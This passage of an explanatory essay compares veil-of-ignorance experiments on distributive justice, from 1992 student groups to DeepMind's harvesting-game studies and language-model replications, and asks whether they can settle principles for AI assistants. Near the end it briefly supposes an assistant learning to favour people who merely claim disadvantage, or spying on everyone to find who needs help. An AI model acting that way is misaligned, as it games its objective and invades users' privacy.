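|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Groups of five, usually by unanimous vote after a discussion | Individuals, without discussion |
| Options | Four principles and any others the group proposed | Two principles |
| What the principle governed | The distribution of income | Which players an AI assistant helped |
| Comparison with people who knew their position | No | Yes |
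| Stakes | Up to about $40 | A bonus of up to £1.50 |
| Test of stability | Three rounds of paid work under the rule, in some sessions | One hypothetical choice with a new field |

The main strength of the 2023 studies is their control condition. DeepMind's researchers randomly assigned people to the veil condition or the control condition, so in studies 1 to 4 they could attribute the difference between the groups to the veil.

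DeepMind's experiments left out the group discussion. In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's 1992 study, groups of five had to agree unanimously on a principle, as the parties do in Rawls's original position. A majority of DeepMind's participants chose the prioritarian principle behind the veil, but they did not have to persuade the minority or compromise with it. Discussion might have changed the result, since support for the floor constraint rose when the 1992 groups talked and voted.

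The stakes were low in both tests. DeepMind's participants believed their bonus depended on the harvest, but the researchers later paid everyone the full £1.50 so that nobody lost money by being generous. The 1992 test of stability was more realistic because students gave up part of their actual earnings, though usually a small part. The advantage of DeepMind's test was that it moved people to a new position and showed whether they would accept the principle from there.

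The principles also differed. The assistant gave away only trees it had collected itself, so the prioritarian principle took nothing from anyone's harvest, and Nozick's objection to taxing what people earn hardly applies. In the real-time game, the prioritarian assistant mainly helped players in the two sparser fields, so it did not give absolute priority to the single worst-off player as the difference principle does.

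Most importantly, DeepMind's participants could not choose a floor constraint. In the sample problem from the 1992 handbook, someone who wants a floor of $14,000 would choose distribution 3. If the only options were distribution 1, which has the highest average but a floor of $12,000, and distribution 4, which has the highest floor, the same person would have to choose distribution 4 and would appear to support the difference principle. Someone satisfied with a floor of $12,000 would choose distribution 1 and appear to support average maximisation. Likewise, supporters of a floor constraint could have chosen either principle in the harvesting game, so the prioritarian majority neither confirms nor refutes the 1992 result.

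In their introduction, Weidinger and colleagues accurately report that Frohlich and Oppenheimer found support for "hybrid" principles that combine a minimum with maximisation. They recommend testing such principles for AI. In their discussion, they cite an early report of the same experiments as agreeing with their own finding that people behind the veil prioritise the worst-off. The two findings agree only loosely. Most of the 1992 groups did guarantee a minimum income, but only one chose to maximise the floor, and without a control group the experiments could not show that the veil had increased concern for the poor. Schildberg-Hörisch's experiment, which they cite at the same point, is better evidence that the veil has an effect, but few of its participants followed maximin.

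### Language models behind the veil

In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's veil-of-ignorance experiment with language models in place of students. They told the models to act like college students, had them take turns discussing the four principles, including the floor constraint, and held secret ballots. The payoffs were only numbers in an imaginary bank balance, and the models could not propose new principles.

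In tests with three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, 29 of 33 groups chose the floor constraint, one chose to maximise the average and three failed to agree. In the basic version of the original experiment, 23 of 34 human groups chose the floor constraint and seven failed to agree. Deck and colleagues conclude that the AI groups were more uniform. But all seven human failures came from the mishandled Warsaw sessions. Among groups that did agree, 29 of 30 AI groups and 23 of 27 human groups chose the floor constraint, which is a smaller difference.

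The results changed considerably with the models and the language.

| AI groups | Floor constraint | Maximum floor | Maximum average | Range constraint | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Other US models | 21 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Chinese models | 15 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| English | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mandarin | 27 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Spanish | 17 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

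Fourteen of the 33 groups of Chinese models chose Rawls's principle, which only one human group had chosen. Groups that worked in Spanish failed to agree almost half the time. The models' training data probably also included writing about Rawls, and perhaps about this experiment. Agreement with the human groups may therefore reflect what the models had learned about the debate, and it does not count as an independent replication.

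In *Fairness Behind the Veil*, a 2025 workshop poster, Dong, Ma and colleagues tested four open-source models individually. The models chose between societies with a high-income and a low-income group, without knowing which group they would join. All four avoided the society with incomes of $100,000 and $10,000, which had the highest average if the groups were equal in size. Microsoft's phi4 consistently chose the society where everyone had $40,000, while Google's gemma3 and Alibaba's qwen3 tended to accept moderate inequality.

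In a second survey, Dong and colleagues added low, moderate or high chances of moving from the lower income to the higher one. Phi4 chose equal incomes with high mobility in all 100 trials, although mobility makes no difference when both incomes are the same. In a third survey, the researchers told the models their starting positions, and the models chose the equal society in only 43 of 782 valid answers. This survey also changed the available levels of mobility, so the drop cannot be attributed to lifting the veil.

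In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) proposes a cleaner comparison in which researchers would give a model the same problem with no identity, with an assigned identity such as employer or worker, and behind a veil. In one veiled version, the model would have an equal chance of being each person, which would help separate Harsanyi's reasoning from Rawls's. Neuman also suggests inventing social groups, with names such as Orins and Belans, so that a model cannot just repeat familiar opinions about real ones.

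## Whether laboratory choices can settle the principles of an AI system

Frohlich and Oppenheimer wanted to learn which principles are just, as well as which ones students prefer. They argued that a principle has a claim to be just if impartial people agree on it, and that laboratory experiments can show which principle that is. If they are right, developers could learn how an AI system ought to behave by running a suitable experiment. The argument gives the floor constraint some support as a rule for dividing income. But it depends on doubtful steps, and most of what an AI system does has little to do with dividing anything.

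### From agreement to validity

Frohlich and Oppenheimer began with a line of reasoning that they found in both Rawls and Harsanyi:

1. Any principle that people would accept unanimously under ideal conditions of impartiality is a valid principle of justice.
2. People would accept principle P unanimously under those conditions.
3. Therefore P is a valid principle of justice.

Rawls and Harsanyi each worked out the second step by reasoning alone and arrived at different principles. Frohlich and Oppenheimer kept the first step and replaced the second with an experiment. They reasoned that their laboratory approximated the ideal conditions, so a principle that groups accepted unanimously there "has a claim" to be valid. Later evidence could still defeat that claim.

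They also argued that a principle that could not win substantial support under ideal conditions is presumably not a valid principle of justice, and that the same presumption applies to a principle that wins almost no support in the laboratory. This counts against the difference principle, which only one of the 81 groups chose and only 4% of students ranked first at the end.

Taken literally, the two arguments conflict. The one group that chose to maximise the floor did so unanimously, which would give the difference principle a claim to validity, but no other group chose it, which makes it rejectable. Frohlich and Oppenheimer avoid this problem later in the book by referring to principles that people affirm "consistently". On that reading, the evidence for the floor constraint is that 63 of 81 groups chose it, and someone has to decide how large a share is enough. They also never say how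 little support makes a principle rejectable. One group in 81 is below any sensible threshold, but the ten that chose the highest average might not be.

Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind claimed less. They wrote that their evidence can inform the question of which principles AI should follow but "cannot conclusively settle the question", because it is about what ought to happen. They call the veil "one viable option" for selecting principles and treat the principles that people choose behind it as candidates for further discussion. In an article for Nautilus, the team described the work as a "proof of concept". They give the results some moral weight because they consider a choice more authoritative if people still endorse it after learning their position. That is reasonable, but they tested endorsement with a single hypothetical choice.

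### Can real people test Rawls's argument?

A follower of Rawls could say that no experiment bears on his argument. Rawls called the original position a "device of representation", meant to clarify the reasons behind convictions that people already hold. Its parties have the knowledge and motives that Rawls assigns them. If five students in Manitoba choose a different principle from the parties, that only shows that the students differ from them.

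Paulo and Pölzler offer two replies. First, in reflective equilibrium as Rawls described it, the choice situation and the principles have to fit together, and each helps to justify the other. The veil could not help to justify the principles if it were only an illustration. Second, even as an illustration, the veil would be a bad one if most people behind it rejected the principles it was supposed to illustrate. They note that although a failed prediction would weaken Rawls's use of the veil, there may be other good arguments for his principles.

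Allard and Cova point out in *What experiments can teach us about justice and impartiality* that Rawls himself described moral theory in 1974 as "a kind of psychology" that studies the moral views people hold. They also argue that ordinary opinion matters for a practical reason. If political philosophy is supposed to help people who disagree live together, even a true theory will fail when its premises make no sense to most citizens.

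How much the objection matters depends on why a developer uses the veil. If a developer adopts the difference principle because of Rawls's reasoning, they have to defend that reasoning, and the students' choices matter little. But a developer who justifies a principle by saying that people chose it fairly is relying on real people, so it matters who they were and how they chose. The case for using the veil to choose AI principles relies mainly on this second kind of justification. Gabriel proposed the veil because he did not want developers to impose a moral theory on people who reasonably reject it.

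Allard and Cova also describe evidence that weakens the first step of the argument. The veil is one way to make people impartial. Another is to ask them to judge as an impartial spectator, who knows everything about a situation and cares equally about everyone in it. In a 2013 experiment by Fernando Aguiar and colleagues, people in the spectator's position made more egalitarian decisions on average than people behind the veil. In 2020, Justin Bruner and Matthew Lindauer asked people which of the two methods a society should use to choose its principles, and neither was clearly more popular. If two impartial methods favour different principles, the choice between them needs a justification that an experiment behind the veil cannot provide.

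### What people bring through the veil

Unlike Rawls's parties, the students in 1992 knew their own sex, talents, religion and politics. Frohlich and Oppenheimer reply that critics must show that the experiment did not reasonably approximate the ideal. They also propose testing whether people's choices get closer to what the theory predicts as the conditions get closer to the ideal.

This is a good test, but Frohlich and Oppenheimer applied it to only one of the conditions. When they made the stakes seem higher, groups did not move towards the difference principle, which is evidence against Rawls. They did not compare their thin veil with a thicker one that also hid people's talents or politics. It is hard to see how they could have, and a veil that hid everything would leave people with no basis for a choice. Frohlich and Oppenheimer consider it a strength of the method that subjects brought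 their real values to the experiment.

But participants' values also affected the result, since how high a group set its income floor depended partly on its members' attitudes to redistribution. People choosing a principle for an AI assistant could likewise agree that it should guarantee everyone some minimum of help, but disagree along political lines about how much.

The list of options can also affect the result. Besides a guaranteed minimum, Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing two egalitarian principles, "provide equal benefits to everyone" and "spend equal time assisting everyone". A simplified harvesting example shows how much these two options would add. Suppose, without help, one player collects 30 trees in a dense field and another collects 10 in a sparse one. An assistant has two hours to divide between them, and gathers 12 trees an hour in the dense field and 4 in the sparse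 one.

| Principle | Assistant's time in the sparse field | Dense field | Sparse field | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximisation | None | 54 | 10 | 64 |
| Maximisation with a floor of 12 trees | 30 minutes | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Equal time | 1 hour | 42 | 14 | 56 |
| Equal benefits | 1 hour 30 minutes | 36 | 16 | 52 |
| Prioritarian | 2 hours | 30 | 18 | 48 |

DeepMind's participants had to choose between the equivalents of the top and bottom rows. Their choices show which of those two they preferred, but they might have preferred another principle if it had been offered.

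The wording of the principles raises a similar doubt, since the veil had no significant effect when DeepMind's researchers labelled them only A and B. People need words to understand what they are choosing, and no description is perfectly neutral. The best remedy is to describe the same principles in several fair ways and rely only on choices that stay the same across the descriptions. Frohlich and Oppenheimer likewise expected that researchers would have to vary the conditions considerably before trusting a result.

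### People who never took part

When five students agree on a rule, they bind only themselves. For other people, the agreement is only evidence of what they would also accept, so it matters who the students were. Frohlich and Oppenheimer ask whether welfare recipients or successful entrepreneurs would have made the same choice, and say that only more experiments can tell. DeepMind's participants were also an unusual group, since they all lived in the UK, were fluent in English and had completed at least 200 online studies each.

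Participants in DeepMind's studies chose alone, so the studies did not produce agreement even within the sample. In four of the five studies, participants believed they were choosing for three other people, who would have no say. Those four studies tested whether one person will choose fairly for others, not whether the others consent.

The 1992 experiments suggest how people respond to a rule someone else has chosen. Low earners corrected more spelling mistakes over time under a rule their group had chosen, but not under a rule the experimenters had imposed. The students also rated how sure they were of their rankings of the principles. Over the three rounds of work, average confidence rose from 3.84 to 4.26 in groups that had chosen unanimously. It stayed at 4.04 in groups that had chosen by majority vote, and the small rise under an imposed rule, from 3.51 to 3.67, was not statistically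 significant.

Agreeing with the rule also mattered, whether or not the group had chosen it. In the last round, recipients of transfers who agreed with the rule corrected an average of 4.90 mistakes, compared with 2.73 for those who preferred another principle. In the first round, the dissenters had corrected slightly more, 3.33 against 2.55. But the comparison involved only 44 recipients, and the dissenters may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the rule.

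AI users might react in a similar way, but these experiments did not test this. If a small panel chose the principles of a widely used assistant, nearly all of the assistant's users would be in the position of the students who had a rule imposed on them, however impartial the panel was. Users who disagreed with the principles might trust the assistant less or try to get around them. The comparison is loose, because the students were earning money under a tax, and those with an imposed rule had missed the discussion as well as the vote.

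Researchers could test the inference directly by giving everyone the same assistant, telling some users that its developer had chosen the principle and others that a panel had chosen it behind a veil, and letting a third group discuss and choose it themselves. If the second group reacted like the first, an impartial panel would have done little to win people's acceptance. Involving everyone in the choice would be hard, however. Frohlich and Oppenheimer doubted that a whole society could take part as their small groups had, and suggested that communes and kibbutzim might be the practical limit.

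### What a rule for distributing help leaves out

Weithman relies on Rawls's claim that the right principle for regulating something "depends on the nature of that thing". Rawls designed his principles for a society's basic institutions. A principle that suits a tax system may not suit an AI assistant, and one that suits a tree-harvesting assistant may not suit a chatbot.

The harvesting assistant had limited help to give, and four players wanted it. But someone who asks a chatbot about a rash is usually not competing with anyone else. That person needs a true answer, a warning if the rash could be dangerous, and some assurance that the question will stay private. An instruction to help the most disadvantaged covers none of these needs. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) quotes a survey respondent whose most important principles for AI, "user privacy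 and prohibition of harmful or misleading content", also fall outside a rule for distributing help.

Rawls's own theory covers more than distribution. Westerstrand (2024), in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, applies his finished principles to organisations that build or use AI, and does not ask anyone to choose behind a veil. She keeps Rawls's order of priority:

1. AI systems must not threaten basic liberties, which include freedom of thought, political liberties, freedom from assault and psychological oppression, and the rule of law.
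2. They must not damage people's opportunities. An organisation that uses AI in hiring or education must deal with bias and explain the results, or else not use AI for that purpose.
3. Any inequalities that AI systems affect must bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged.

The order of these aims matters when they conflict. Westerstrand argues that mass surveillance that reduces freedom of thought would be wrong even if it benefited the worst-off. A bank's lending system could respect everyone's liberties and treat applicants without bias, but still fail the third requirement because the bank's shareholders gained the most.

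Westerstrand's guidelines show that the veil experiments leave out the higher-ranked parts of Rawls's theory, though she does not criticise the experiments herself. The prioritarian principle resembles the lowest-ranked part. An assistant that followed only that principle could spy on everyone to find out who needed help.

The order of Westerstrand's three principles cannot settle conflicts between basic liberties, such as when surveillance might prevent some assaults. She acknowledges this, and also that her guidelines assume a liberal democracy. She takes the difference principle from Rawls without defending it, although it did very badly in the 1992 experiments. Bruner's subjects also put total welfare ahead of equal opportunity when the two conflicted, so the public might not accept her order of priority.

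Researchers could use the veil to choose other kinds of rules. Paulo and Pölzler cite the philosopher Joseph Carens, who argued for open borders by imagining people who did not know where they would be born. Before learning whether they would be employers or applicants, people could decide whether an AI hiring system must explain its rejections. The veil helps here because employers and applicants have different interests. It helps much less with moral disagreements. A believer and an atheist may disagree about whether a chatbot should write jokes about a religion, and hiding their incomes or jobs will not change that. Rawls's thicker veil would also hide their beliefs, but no experimenter can do this.

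Choosing a principle is also different from getting a system to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* explains that Rawls's parties assume everyone will comply strictly with the principles they choose. DeepMind's participants could make a similar assumption, because the assistant in the game did what the chosen principle required. A real assistant might misjudge who is disadvantaged, or learn to favour people who merely claim to be disadvantaged. People who knew how often it made such mistakes might choose a different principle.

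### Other ways of choosing principles

Developers already train some language models on a "constitution", a list of principles written in ordinary language. Bell and colleagues propose a way to build one from two kinds of comments from the public: the reasons people give for preferring one chatbot answer to another, and general statements about how AI should behave. A language model rewrites each comment as one or more principles. Software then groups similar principles, the model summarises each group, and the highest-scoring summaries become the constitution.

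The reasons matter because a preference alone can mislead. In one of their examples, a user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!", and an annotator prefers the longer of two polite requests for clarification because the shorter one sounded snarky and dismissive. A program given only the choice might conclude that people like detailed answers. When Bell and colleagues compared their constitution with one inferred from preferences alone, people preferred theirs, both for themselves and for general use. The two constitutions made little difference to how well models performed on standard tests.

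This method gives the public far more influence over the options than DeepMind's participants had. But the contributors know their own position and can ask for whatever suits them. The researchers' technical decisions also affect the outcome. For the general statements, they chose the number of groups by assuming that each should represent at least three contributions, so a concern that only one person raises may be left out.

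People could also vote on the principles. In Collective Constitutional AI, which Saffron Huang and others proposed in 2024, participants suggest principles and vote on a selection of them. Researchers in social choice, the study of how to combine individual views into a group decision, have developed many ways to count such votes. A vote can include far more people than a laboratory discussion, but a majority may choose principles that benefit itself at a minority's expense, which the veil is designed to prevent. A developer could combine the methods by collecting candidate principles from the public, using the veil to compare those that affect people's interests differently, and putting the results to a wider vote.

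*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which Gabriel co-wrote, criticizes both preferences and written principles. A preference records what someone chose but not why. Written principles, such as those in OpenAI's Model Spec, leave the AI system to work out what vague words mean in a new situation. The paper gives the example of an AI moderator that bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur.

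Edelman and colleagues would prefer to give AI systems a more structured account of people's values and the reasons behind them. They list a contractualist model of normative reasoning as one approach. Contractualists hold that the right rules are those that people could justify to one another, so such a system might predict what the people affected could accept in each new case instead of applying a principle a panel chose in advance. Edelman and colleagues say that these models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. A developer would also have to show that the system's predictions were correct, which would again require asking real people.
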